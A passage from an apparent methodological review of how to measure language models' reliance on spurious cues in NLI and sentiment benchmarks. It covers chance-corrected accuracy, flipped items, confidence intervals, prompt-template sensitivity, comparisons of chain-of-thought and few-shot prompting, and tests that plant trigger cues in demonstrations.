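The relative drop treats lucky guesses as if they were skill. LLaMA2's 36.4% on original NLI items is barely above the 33.3% that a model would get by picking one of the three labels at random. If g is the accuracy from guessing, accuracy above chance is

A′ = (A − g) / (1 − g)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. When g is the same for both sets, the share of above-chance accuracy that a method loses is

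L = D / (A_orig − g)

| NLI, model and method | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, few-shot | 26 | 34% | 61% |
| LLaMA3, chain-of-thought | 20 | 27% | 48% |
| LLaMA3, self-consistency | 19 | 25% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 43 | 58% | 105% |
| GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | 22 | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 21 | 27% | 48% |
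| LLaMA2, few-shot | 17 | 47% | too close to chance |
| LLaMA2, chain-of-thought | 4 | 14% | starts below chance |
| LLaMA2, self-consistency | 7 | 19% | too close to chance |

LLaMA2 with chain-of-thought prompting on NLI has the smallest absolute drop of the 27 comparisons. This isn't evidence of robustness, because its accuracy on the original data was only 29.5%, already below chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when the two sets have different numbers of labels, as MNLI and HANS do. After the correction, Min and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o become 86.5% on MNLI and 64% on HANS, so the difference grows from 9 points to 22.5. For BERT, the difference grows from 32 points to 72.

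Real models rarely guess evenly among the three labels, though. The number and antonym edits probably produce mostly contradictions, so a model that seldom answers "contradiction" could score well below a third on them. LLaMA2 scored 19.4% with few-shot prompting, about eight standard errors below chance, so it wasn't guessing evenly. A strong preference for the wrong labels could explain this score, as could answers that the scoring program failed to read.

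### The gap between cue-aligned and cue-opposed items

None of these measures refers to a cue. When a tester can sort the items by whether the cue gives the right answer, a more direct measure is

Gap = A_aligned − A_opposed

Mueller and colleagues measured GPT-4's scores on HANS at 97% and 64%, a gap of 33 points. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their items by cue, so their scores can't be used to calculate a gap.

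Unlike the absolute drop, the gap doesn't depend on the share of cue-aligned items in each set. If that share is ρ_orig for the original set and ρ_adv for the adversarial set, and accuracy on each kind of item is the same in both, then

D = (ρ_orig − ρ_adv) × Gap

Like the drop, the gap doesn't show overall accuracy. A model that scores 60% and 27% has the same gap as GPT-4. The gap can also reflect a preference for one label rather than reliance on the cue. On HANS, all cue-aligned items are entailments and all cue-opposed items are non-entailments, so a model that leans towards "entailment" for any reason will show a gap. Where the data allows, comparing items that share a label is better. For the negation cue, this could mean comparing accuracy on contradictions with and without "not" in the hypothesis.

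### Items that flip between right and wrong

If each adversarial item is an edited version of an original one, the tester can follow individual items. Let b be the number of pairs where the model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, c the number where the reverse happens, and n the number of pairs. Then

D = (b − c) / n

F = (b + c) / n

where F is the share of pairs that flip. A small drop can hide many flips. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) has an example from a different kind of experiment, which compared pipelines that give a language model a second pass at a question. Between two versions of one pipeline, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, differed by 5.1 points. Behind that difference, 22 questions had flipped one way and 32 the other. The percentages correspond to 198 questions, so 27% of them flipped.

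The flip share doesn't show the direction of the change, so it is best to report b and c separately. When an edit changes the correct label, it is also best to count changes in correctness rather than changes in the answer. For example, if "Tasty burgers" becomes "Terrible burgers", a model that was right about the original and keeps its answer is now wrong.

Some items flip between correct and incorrect even when the prompt is only harmlessly reworded. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people grade two models' answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks, with each question asked under 12 differently worded prompt templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. Two templates would cause fewer flips than twelve, but the share of items that flip still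 means little unless it is compared with the share that flip when the same items are harmlessly reworded.

### Sampling error

The test items are a sample of the items that someone could have written, so a different sample would give a different drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard errors for an accuracy and for the difference between accuracies on two separate sets of items:

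SE(A) = √(A(1 − A) / n)

SE(D) = √(SE(A_orig)² + SE(A_adv)²)

For GPT-3.5 with few-shot prompting on NLI, accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points on the 810 original items and 1.7 on the 754 adversarial ones, so the standard error of the drop is 2.3 points. The drop is 43.2 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% confidence interval of 38.7 to 47.6 points. With chain-of-thought prompting, the interval is 17.1 to 26.5. For LLaMA2 with chain-of-thought prompting, it is −0.4 to 8.5, so that drop could be zero.

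Comparing two drops needs more data than measuring one. If all four accuracies were independent, GPT-3.5's drop on NLI would be 21.3 ± 6.5 points smaller with chain-of-thought than with few-shot prompting, which is clearly more than noise. LLaMA3's drop on sentiment would be 3.3 ± 5.9 points larger with chain-of-thought, so the table gives no good reason to think that chain-of-thought made LLaMA3 less robust on sentiment.

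The accuracies aren't really independent, because both methods answered the same reviews and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller's formula for two sets of scores on the same items takes this into account:

SE(A₁ − A₂) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, item by item. For the 3.3-point difference to reach significance at the 5% level, r would have to be about 0.7. Finding r requires the results for each item, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain.

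These intervals also assume that the items within a set are independent. There are 1,239 adversarial reviews and only 638 original ones, so if the adversarial reviews are all edits of those originals, many must share an original. A model that misreads a review may fail on all of its edited versions. Symmetric FEVER has the same problem because its items come in groups of four that share claims and evidence. Miller treats such groups as clusters and includes the correlations within each cluster in the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error.

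Small subsets need a different formula. If a model gets all 20 items in a cue-opposed subset right, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 20 out of 20 correct, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

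### When a paired test is possible

To test the drop itself with pairs, the tester must know which original each adversarial item came from and must have the model's result on both. McNemar's test then ignores the pairs where nothing flipped. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

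Suppose that each of the 754 adversarial NLI items had a matching original, and that a model's accuracy dropped by 4 points, or 30 items. If 60 items went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, χ² would be 10 and the 95% interval would be 4.0 ± 2.4 points. If the numbers were 160 and 130, so many items would flip that pairing wouldn't help. χ² would be only 3.1, and the interval, 4.0 ± 4.4 points, would be no narrower than if the two sets were treated as unrelated.

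Zhang and colleagues' published scores can't be used for a paired test. They sampled 810 original NLI items and 754 adversarial ones, so at least some originals have no partner, and they report totals rather than results for each pair. Symmetric FEVER has no one-to-one match between its items and the originals. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt, uses McNemar's test to compare two prompts on the same items and an unpaired test to compare groups of different items.

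### What to hold fixed

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so the tester has to keep everything except the data the same between the original and adversarial runs.

For each test item, Zhang and colleagues gave all the few-shot methods the same demonstrations, one per label in these three tasks, taken only from original data. They chose the demonstrations most similar to the item's text. Editing an item can change which ones are chosen, so part of a drop may come from worse demonstrations rather than from the edit. The simplest check is to reuse the demonstrations chosen for the unedited item. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, avoided the problem by using the same two demonstrations, in the same order, for every item in a task.

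The program that extracts the answers can also cause a drop. Zhang and colleagues took the text after the words "answer is" as the model's answer, so a correct answer phrased differently may count as wrong. This may have happened elsewhere in their study. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-3.5 with few-shot prompting scored 2.1% on exact matches, while the much weaker LLaMA2 scored 41.2%, although GPT-3.5 probably knew more than 2% of the answers.

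An extraction rule can fail more often on one set than on the other. Suppose a model is right on 76% of the items where the program can read its answer, on both sets, and unreadable answers count as wrong. If 2% of answers are unreadable on the original set and 12% on the adversarial set, measured accuracy falls from 74.5% to 66.9% even though the model reasons equally well on both. Reporting the share of unreadable answers for each set would reveal this.

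Temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, should also be the same for both sets. Miller describes a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across items from one third to one. Sampling at the normal temperature gives an average accuracy of 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, and accuracy rises to 75%. Running the original set at zero and the adversarial set at the normal temperature would therefore produce a drop of 8 points even if the two sets contained the same items.

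The number of sampled answers matters for a similar reason. Averaging the scores of several answers per item makes the accuracy estimate more precise without changing its expected value. In another of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly across items, averaging four answers instead of using one halves the variance of the estimate. Voting over several answers changes the expected accuracy, so a self-consistency test needs the same number of votes on both sets. Zhang and colleagues used 40 samples for self-consistency, which may partly explain any difference between its scores and those for chain-of-thought prompting.

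### Why one template isn't enough

A prompt template is the fixed text and layout around an item, such as "Question:" and "Answer:". Seleznyov and colleagues varied only the layout: capital letters, spacing, separators and the style of the answer options. They measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts, and averaged it over ten tasks.

| Model | Spread (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
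|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The two larger models were much steadier, but on some single tasks their spread still reached 8 to 10 points.

If a tester uses the same template for both sets, some of its effect cancels in the drop, depending on how similarly it affects accuracy on each set. A template that raises or lowers accuracy equally on both doesn't change the drop. If its effects on the two sets are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, as for Llama 3.1 8B, the drop has a standard deviation of about 7 points across templates. That is larger than most of the differences between prompting methods in Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA3 results.

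Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested Gemma 2 9B with 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they scored the model by the probability it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether its written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Human graders largely agreed with the judge.

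Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite when they compared two ways of scoring. For Gemma 2 9B, comparing the probabilities of the answer options gave a standard deviation across templates of about 1.5 points, while requiring an exact match with the written answer gave about 16. So neither method is reliable in general, and the exact-match rule may account for much of the 16 points. Good scoring seems to remove much of the variation between templates, but a tester can't know how much remains without trying several.

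A tester who uses several templates should calculate the drop for each one and report the average and standard deviation. Reporting only the drop for the template that does best on the original set would exaggerate the drop, because part of that template's high score is luck that won't carry over to the adversarial set. When comparing two prompting methods, the tester should use matching templates for both and check whether the difference between their drops has the same sign under most of them.

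## Comparing zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested models on their Shortcut Suite with and without demonstrations, and with and without chain of thought. They concluded that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on cues, that few-shot prompts generally do worse than zero-shot ones, and that larger models rely on cues more unless they use chain of thought. Each conclusion holds for some of the models they tested. But much of the evidence comes from changes in how often a model answers "entailment", which can raise accuracy on one half of a test set while lowering it on the other.

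### Eight models and four prompts

The eight main models date from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, three sizes of LLaMA2 (7B, 13B and 70B), ChatGLM3 6B and Mistral 7B. The few-shot prompts contain three randomly chosen MNLI pairs with their labels, and the chain-of-thought version adds GPT-4's analysis of each pair.

Each test set has 3,000 pairs. The edited MNLI sets cover negation, position and style. The HANS sets cover one overlap cue each (lexical overlap, subsequence or constituent), and half the pairs in each HANS set are cue-aligned and half are cue-opposed. This table shows accuracies in percent, averaged over the eight models. The HANS rows are also averaged over the three cues.

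| Test set | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Negation | 45.4 | 43.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Position | 48.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| Style | 50.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| HANS, cue-aligned | 76.7 | 88.8 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| HANS, cue-opposed | 52.0 | 38.9 | 57.2 | 46.4 |

Without demonstrations, chain of thought raised average accuracy by 5 points on the original set and by 6 on the negation set, so the drop between them shrank by about 1 point, from 12.4 to 11.5. The position and style drops also changed by less than 1 point. On average, chain of thought made the models better at NLI in general, but the edits still lowered their accuracy by about as much as before.

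GPT-4 and Gemini Pro did better than this average. With few-shot chain-of-thought, GPT-4's accuracy on the negation set rose from 54.3% to 67.3%, while its accuracy on the original set fell slightly, from 85.6% to 83.0%. Its drop from the original set to the negation set shrank from 31 points to 16, and Gemini Pro's shrank from 23 points to 9. With zero-shot chain-of-thought, Mistral 7B's drop grew from 11 points to 23, although the model became more accurate on both sets.

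GPT-4's zero-shot errors on the negation set look like reliance on the cue, since Yuan and colleagues found that it answered "contradiction" more often there than on the original set. But the cue may not explain all of its 31-point drop. Two of the six added phrases are doubtful truisms, which makes about 11% of the labels questionable. When Yuan and colleagues made the same kind of insertion in a sentiment test, where an added truism shouldn't change the label, GPT-4 lost only 2.8 points.

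### Separating word order from label preference

Yuan and colleagues subtract the accuracy on each half of the HANS items from the accuracy on the original set. By this measure, GPT-3.5 with few-shot prompting drops 52 points on cue-opposed constituent items, from 61.7% to 9.3%. The subtraction compares accuracy on a three-label task with accuracy on items whose correct label is always non-entailment.

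The chance score on such a set is unclear. Yuan and colleagues use 50%, but their chain-of-thought prompt offers three labels. If "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, guessing evenly among the three labels would get 67% of the cue-opposed items right. Guesses that favored "entailment" would score lower, down to zero if every guess were "entailment".

Averaging the two halves avoids this problem. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50% on average, so the formula for accuracy above chance becomes

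A′ = (A − 0.5) / 0.5 = A_aligned + A_opposed − 1

If a model ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" for a share p of the items, it scores p on the cue-aligned half and 1 − p on the cue-opposed half. A′ is then zero for any p. The gap between the two scores measures how strongly the model favours "entailment" on these items.

ChatGLM3 is the extreme case. With few-shot prompting, it scored 100% on the cue-aligned half and 0% on the cue-opposed half for all three cues, so its gap is 100 points and A′ is zero. A model that always follows the overlap cue would get these scores, but so would one that always answers "entailment". The second description fits ChatGLM3 better because it scored only 35.6% on the original set, where always answering "entailment" would score 33.3%.

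LLaMA2 70B had almost the same few-shot scores on HANS, averaging 99.8% on entailment pairs and 2.8% on non-entailment pairs. But it scored 57.8% on the original set. Since only a third of the pairs in that set are entailments, it must have given other labels to at least 24% of the set. Something about the HANS pairs, probably their word overlap, made it answer "entailment" almost every time.

### Chain of thought on HANS

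On the original set, average accuracy above chance rose from 37% with zero-shot prompting to 44% with zero-shot chain-of-thought and 46% with few-shot chain-of-thought. On HANS, the figures were 29%, 31% and 28%. So chain of thought hardly improved the models' ability to tell entailed pairs from others when all the words overlapped. This table gives the scores behind some of the largest changes for chain of thought and demonstrations.

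| Model and cue | Change from zero-shot to | Cue-aligned (%) | Cue-opposed (%) | Above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 13B, constituent | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 95.9 → 53.9 | 0.8 → 41.7 | −3 → −4 |
| GPT-4, constituent | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 96.7 → 96.0 | 80.0 → 94.0 | 77 → 90 |
| GPT-4, subsequence | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 95.8 → 98.0 | 73.5 → 61.3 | 69 → 59 |
| GPT-3.5, constituent | Few-shot | 67.5 → 96.7 | 40.2 → 9.3 | 8 → 6 |
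| GPT-3.5, lexical overlap | Few-shot | 69.5 → 93.3 | 83.8 → 38.7 | 53 → 32 |
| GPT-4, constituent | Few-shot | 96.7 → 94.0 | 80.0 → 92.0 | 77 → 86 |
| LLaMA2 7B, lexical overlap | Few-shot | 76.9 → 66.5 | 40.0 → 75.3 | 17 → 42 |

Yuan and colleagues cite LLaMA2 13B's 41-point gain on cue-opposed constituent items as evidence for chain of thought, but the model also lost 42 points on the cue-aligned items. Without chain of thought it answered "entailment" to nearly everything, and with chain of thought it gave that answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In a sense the model stopped following the cue, but it didn't start using the sentence structure.

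GPT-4's gain on constituent items is a real improvement, because its cue-aligned accuracy hardly changed. On subsequence items, though, its cue-opposed accuracy fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. The choice of prompt mostly changed which kind of HANS item GPT-4 got wrong. Averaged over the three cues, its accuracy above chance was 81% with zero-shot prompting, 82% with few-shot, 81% with zero-shot chain-of-thought and 80% with few-shot chain-of-thought.

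These figures are also less precise than you would expect from 3,000 pairs per set. Outside the zero-shot setting, all 36 HANS scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 150, so these models probably answered 150 pairs in each half of a set rather than 1,500. If so, and if the zero-shot run used all 1,500, the 95% interval for GPT-4's fall on subsequence items is about 4 to 20 points. Each half also has only five templates, so a change in how GPT-4 handled one sentence pattern could account for the whole fall.

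### When demonstrations hurt

Without chain of thought, adding three demonstrations raised the average gap between the halves of HANS from 25 points to 50. With chain of thought, the gap rose from 16 points to 35. Average accuracy above chance changed much less, from 29% to 28% without chain of thought and from 31% to 28% with it. So the demonstrations generally made the models answer "entailment" more often without making them much worse at telling entailment pairs from non-entailment pairs.

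GPT-3.5's drop on constituent items, from 40.2% to 9.3%, is mostly a change of this kind, since it was already close to chance with zero-shot prompting. Its result on lexical overlap is more worrying, because it could tell those pairs apart fairly well without demonstrations and lost much of that ability when demonstrations were added.

Demonstrations from ordinary data don't always make a model rely more on the cue. With them, GPT-4 improved from 80.0% to 92.0% on cue-opposed constituent items and lost less than 3 points on the cue-aligned ones. LLaMA2 7B gained 35 points on cue-opposed lexical overlap items but lost 10 points on the cue-aligned ones.

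The labels of the three demonstrations could explain some of this variation. Three pairs drawn at random from a pool with equal numbers of each label have only a 22% chance of covering all three labels. A prompt with two entailments and no contradiction might encourage the answer "entailment". Yuan and colleagues don't report results for different draws, so it's hard to know how much of the harm balanced labels would remove.

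They did try demonstrations from the adversarial sets themselves. For GPT-3.5, average accuracy on cue-opposed HANS items was 61% with zero-shot prompting, 24% with MNLI demonstrations and 61% with demonstrations from the matching set. Yuan and colleagues describe the last result as still worse than zero-shot, but that holds for only two of the nine adversarial columns in their results, the cue-opposed subsequence and constituent items. Cue-aligned accuracy rose from 65% to 83%, so GPT-3.5 became better at telling the pairs apart. It seems that the harm came from the particular demonstrations, rather than from having any at all. (Planting a cue in the demonstrations on purpose is a separate experiment.)

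A tester who can see the probability of each answer can remove a label preference more directly. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) calculated the average score a model gave each label across all the items in a condition, and subtracted it before choosing the highest-scoring label. They measured NLI accuracy after a program deleted all the nouns. With the nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on the intact text. It appeared to keep only 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but the correction raised this to 49%. Label preference is evidently still a problem with current models.

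### Reading the explanations

Chain of thought also gives a tester written reasoning to inspect. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the premise is "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis is "The professor recommended the bankers". Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the same idea, called the sentences syntactically identical and answered "entailment". Here the written steps only justify the answer that the subsequence cue suggests.

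Yuan and colleagues sorted the errors into three types. The first is distraction, in which a model attends to irrelevant text. Given an item that began with "red is red" repeated five times, one model described the premise in its analysis as a series of repetitions and left out the sentence that followed. Seven of the eight models were least accurate on the position set when the phrases came at the start of the premise or hypothesis, while GPT-4 was least accurate when they came at the end of the hypothesis.

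In the second type, called disguised comprehension, a model swaps one meaning for another. For example, a model read "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as "The doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers". The third type is logical fallacy, such as concluding that a judge knew a lawyer because the judge knew that the lawyer had thanked an actor.

Yuan and colleagues measured consistency automatically by having a separate NLI model compare every pair of steps in an explanation, including the final answer. An explanation passed only if no pair had a probability of contradiction above one third. Most of the models' explanations failed, and they took this as a sign that contradictory reasoning contributes to the errors.

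The measure doesn't seem reliable enough to support that conclusion. On cue-opposed lexical overlap items, GPT-4 answered every question correctly, yet only 11.3% of its explanations passed. A sound explanation here has to mention both "the lawyer encouraged the actor" and "the actor encouraged the lawyer", and the checking model may flag those as a contradiction. On the negation set, GPT-4's accuracy was 23 points lower than on the original set, but more of its explanations passed (57.0% against 34.7%).

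Long explanations are also more likely to fail. A five-step explanation has ten pairs of steps, so if the checker wrongly flagged 5% of pairs, independently, about 40% of sound five-step explanations would fail. A second measure, the similarity between BERT's representations of the prompt and the output, stayed between 83% and 93% for every model and test set, which is too narrow a range to be very useful.

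Yuan and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence as a percentage. It rarely fell below 60% and was often far above the actual accuracy, especially on the adversarial sets. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether a cue has misled it. The wider gap on the adversarial sets could come from lower accuracy alone, without any rise in confidence. For example, if stated confidence stays at 85% while accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, the gap grows from 20 points to 35.

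### Do larger models rely on cues more?

The claim that larger models rely more on cues, at least without chain of thought, is based mainly on results from the LLaMA models. This table shows the average accuracy of the three LLaMA2 models on cue-opposed HANS items.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 37% | 56% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 16% | 24% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 43% | 3% |

The few-shot scores fit the claim, but the zero-shot scores don't, since the largest model did best. The LLaMA3 results are also mixed. With zero-shot prompting, the 70B model scored 11.1% on cue-opposed constituent items, against 40.1% for the 8B model, but it did better on lexical overlap (96.8% against 89.2%). Averaged over the three cues, their accuracy above chance was nearly the same (42% and 43%). GPT-4, which is presumably much larger than any of these models, had the highest average cue-opposed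 accuracy under all four prompts.

Comparing models of different sizes is more informative when they share their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3, an open model family. After they deleted the nouns from MNLI, the 7B model kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy and the 32B model kept 70%. This suggests that a model can answer from what remains, such as negation words. The test is less direct than HANS, but it gives no sign that the larger model depended more on such cues.

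A larger model may learn more from its demonstrations, including patterns the tester didn't intend. That would fit the few-shot scores for LLaMA2, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4 improved with the same kind of prompt.

### GPT-3 compared with fine-tuned models

An earlier study, *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022), reached a more favourable conclusion about few-shot prompting, partly because it instead compared GPT-3 with models that others had fine-tuned for each task. The researchers gave the code-davinci-002 version of GPT-3 16 demonstrations from ordinary data. Besides HANS and PAWS, they tested it on AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial edits to five standard language tasks.

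| Model | MNLI → HANS | QQP → PAWS | Ordinary → adversarial, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2 → 71.4 | 91.3 → 40.1 | not listed |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1 → 77.1 | 89.0 → 39.5 | 91.7 → 51.7 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 77.6 → 75.3 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |

GPT-3 was less accurate than the fine-tuned models on ordinary data but more accurate on most of the adversarial data, though RoBERTa scored slightly higher on HANS. GPT-3's accuracy fell by 2.3 points from MNLI to HANS, but this understates the drop because guessing scores higher on HANS, which has two labels, than on MNLI, which has three. Correcting for chance leaves the ranking unchanged, with drops of about 16 points for GPT-3, 29 for RoBERTa and 37 for BERT.

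On HANS, GPT-3 was less accurate on cue-opposed items than on cue-aligned ones for two of the three cues. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 53.7% on subsequence items, a gap of 30 points, and from 87.2% to 42.2% on constituent items, a gap of 45 points. On lexical overlap, it scored higher on cue-opposed items (96.9%) than on cue-aligned ones (87.9%), the opposite of the expected pattern. Si and colleagues thought the bias most likely came from pretraining. Yuan and colleagues also found lexical overlap the easiest of the three cues for most models and constituent the hardest.

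GPT-3's 73.7% accuracy on PAWS may not be far above what a model would score by always answering "no". Si and colleagues seem to have used the Quora part of PAWS, since they paired it with QQP, and about 69% of the items in that part are non-paraphrases. GPT-3 still did much better than the fine-tuned models, which scored 40%.

The number of demonstrations also mattered. With four QQP demonstrations instead of 16, GPT-3 scored 78.2% on QQP and 80.5% on PAWS. The extra 12 therefore raised accuracy on ordinary data by 5 points and lowered it on adversarial data by 7, which is similar to the harm in Yuan and colleagues' results but smaller. With 16 demonstrations, an older GPT-3 version, text-davinci-001, scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, so few-shot prompting alone didn't make a model robust.

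When the test questions differed in subject matter rather than in cues, the choice of demonstrations made no difference on average. Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on reading questions from six new sources, with demonstrations either from those sources or from the older ones, and the average score was 77.2% both times. They suggest that demonstrations may mostly show the model what the task is, in which case examples from another source would work just as well. That doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 scored very differently on HANS with MNLI demonstrations than with HANS demonstrations.

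### Partial repeats with newer models

No published study seems to have repeated all four prompts on the same cue sets with models from 2025 or 2026. Some studies cover parts of the comparison, mostly with models from 2024.

Honda and Oka's *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) gave models eight demonstrations, either with labels alone or with a written explanation for each label. The format with explanations is close to few-shot chain-of-thought. For GPT-4o, explanations lowered accuracy on HANS from 88.1% to 86.4%, a smaller change than the variation between random draws of demonstrations and test items. Explanations raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.5% on a stress test that includes added negations, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the first round of ANLI. Accuracy on ordinary NLI data fell by 1 point. These results are fairly similar to the earlier ones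 for GPT-4, with some benefit on edited text and none on HANS.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did not benefit from explanations on the stress test, where its accuracy went from 84.3% to 83.4%. On ordinary data, explanations lowered its accuracy by 4 points.

Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with five demonstrations. Its accuracy on HANS was the same as with zero-shot prompts, and its accuracy on MNLI was 2 points lower. The demonstrations for each test came from that dataset's own training set, so the result is consistent with GPT-3.5's accuracy recovering when its demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test. The experiment doesn't show whether MNLI demonstrations would still lower GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS.

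Results from other tasks also suggest that chain of thought has a limited effect. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models infer associations that the data doesn't support. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced these errors somewhat, but three GPT models still made more of them than people did. On image tasks, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found no significant improvement from chain of thought.

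A true zero-shot baseline has also become harder to run. Many newer models write out reasoning without being asked, which is the subject of *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). Reasoning models do so by design, but that doesn't guarantee a good score. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report that a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.1% on HANS lexical overlap items. To compare prompts fairly, a tester has to switch off the built-in reasoning or at least record when it occurs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched it off for seven of their eight models, but the eighth, Grok 4.7, has no setting for this.

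## Testing for misleading cues in few-shot examples

Demonstrations can teach a model a cue along with the task, so testers can plant a cue in them and check whether the model follows it. They then control how often the cue occurs and how well it predicts the label, which they can't do for a cue the model learned in training.

### Planting a cue

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this test on two GPT-2 models and on four models from OPT, an open family with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters in the versions they used. The procedure has four steps:

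1. Choose a target label, such as "positive", and a trigger, which is a word or sentence with no bearing on the task, such as "This is a shortcut."
2. Add the trigger to the demonstrations that have the target label, and to no others.
3. Add the trigger to test items whose correct label is not the target label.
4. Subtract the accuracy on these items from the accuracy with ordinary prompts and ordinary test items.

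The trigger predicts the label perfectly in the prompt but always predicts the wrong label in the test. In the main experiment, each prompt had four demonstrations, and the trigger came at the end of the text.

On SST2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, OPT-13B's accuracy fell by 20.63 points with a one-word trigger and by 33.72 points with a trigger sentence. The added text itself could have caused part of these drops by making the demonstrations less useful or the test items harder to read. Tang and colleagues therefore ran two controls, one with the trigger only in the demonstrations and one with it only in the test items. This table shows OPT-13B's accuracy on SST2 in percent.

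| Demonstrations | Ordinary test items | Test items with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 | within 4 points of 96.0 |
| With the trigger word | 94.5 | 75.4 |
| With the trigger sentence | 92.5 | 62.3 |

When the trigger was only in the demonstrations, accuracy changed by less than 5 points for every model and dataset except one, where GPT2-large gained 6.4 points. When it was only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large drops appeared only when the trigger was in both places, as you would expect if the model had learned to connect the trigger with a label.

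OPT-13B may have scored about 62% because it followed the cue, but it would have scored about the same if seeing the same odd sentence repeatedly had confused it and it had guessed on about three-quarters of the items. A useful third control, adding the trigger to test items that do have the target label, would separate these explanations, because the model should do well on those items if it follows the cue but not if it is confused. GPT2-large scored 12% on SST2 with the trigger word, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been following the word, not confused.

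The trigger can be a writing style instead of an obvious insertion. The models used style as a cue when the demonstrations with one label were in biblical or Shakespearean English. A style cue is closer to what could happen by accident, for example if someone takes all the positive examples from one website and all the negative ones from another. The choice of trigger word also matters, but the paper gives it as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. "Movie" would be an imperfect cue in movie reviews, since it could appear under either label.

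### The claim about larger models

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to follow a planted cue. They tested each model on four datasets with two triggers, which gives eight drops per model. The table shows some of these drops, in points, and the average of all eight. CR is a set of product reviews.

| Model | SST2, word | SST2, sentence | CR, sentence | Average of all eight |
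|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 19.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 | 18.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 19.5 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 25.9 |

OPT-13B had the largest drop in six of the eight cases. But with the trigger sentence on CR, it had the smallest drop of the four models and was the only one whose accuracy stayed above 50%. The three smaller models have nearly the same average, although the largest of them has five times as many parameters as the smallest. So the trend within OPT depends on a single model, which could differ from the others for reasons other than size.

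The claim has less support on a second kind of task, where the model has to copy information from a sentence. For example, "##" surrounds a film director's name in the demonstrations but an actor's name in the test item. OPT-1.3B lost more accuracy than OPT-13B in all four of these comparisons.

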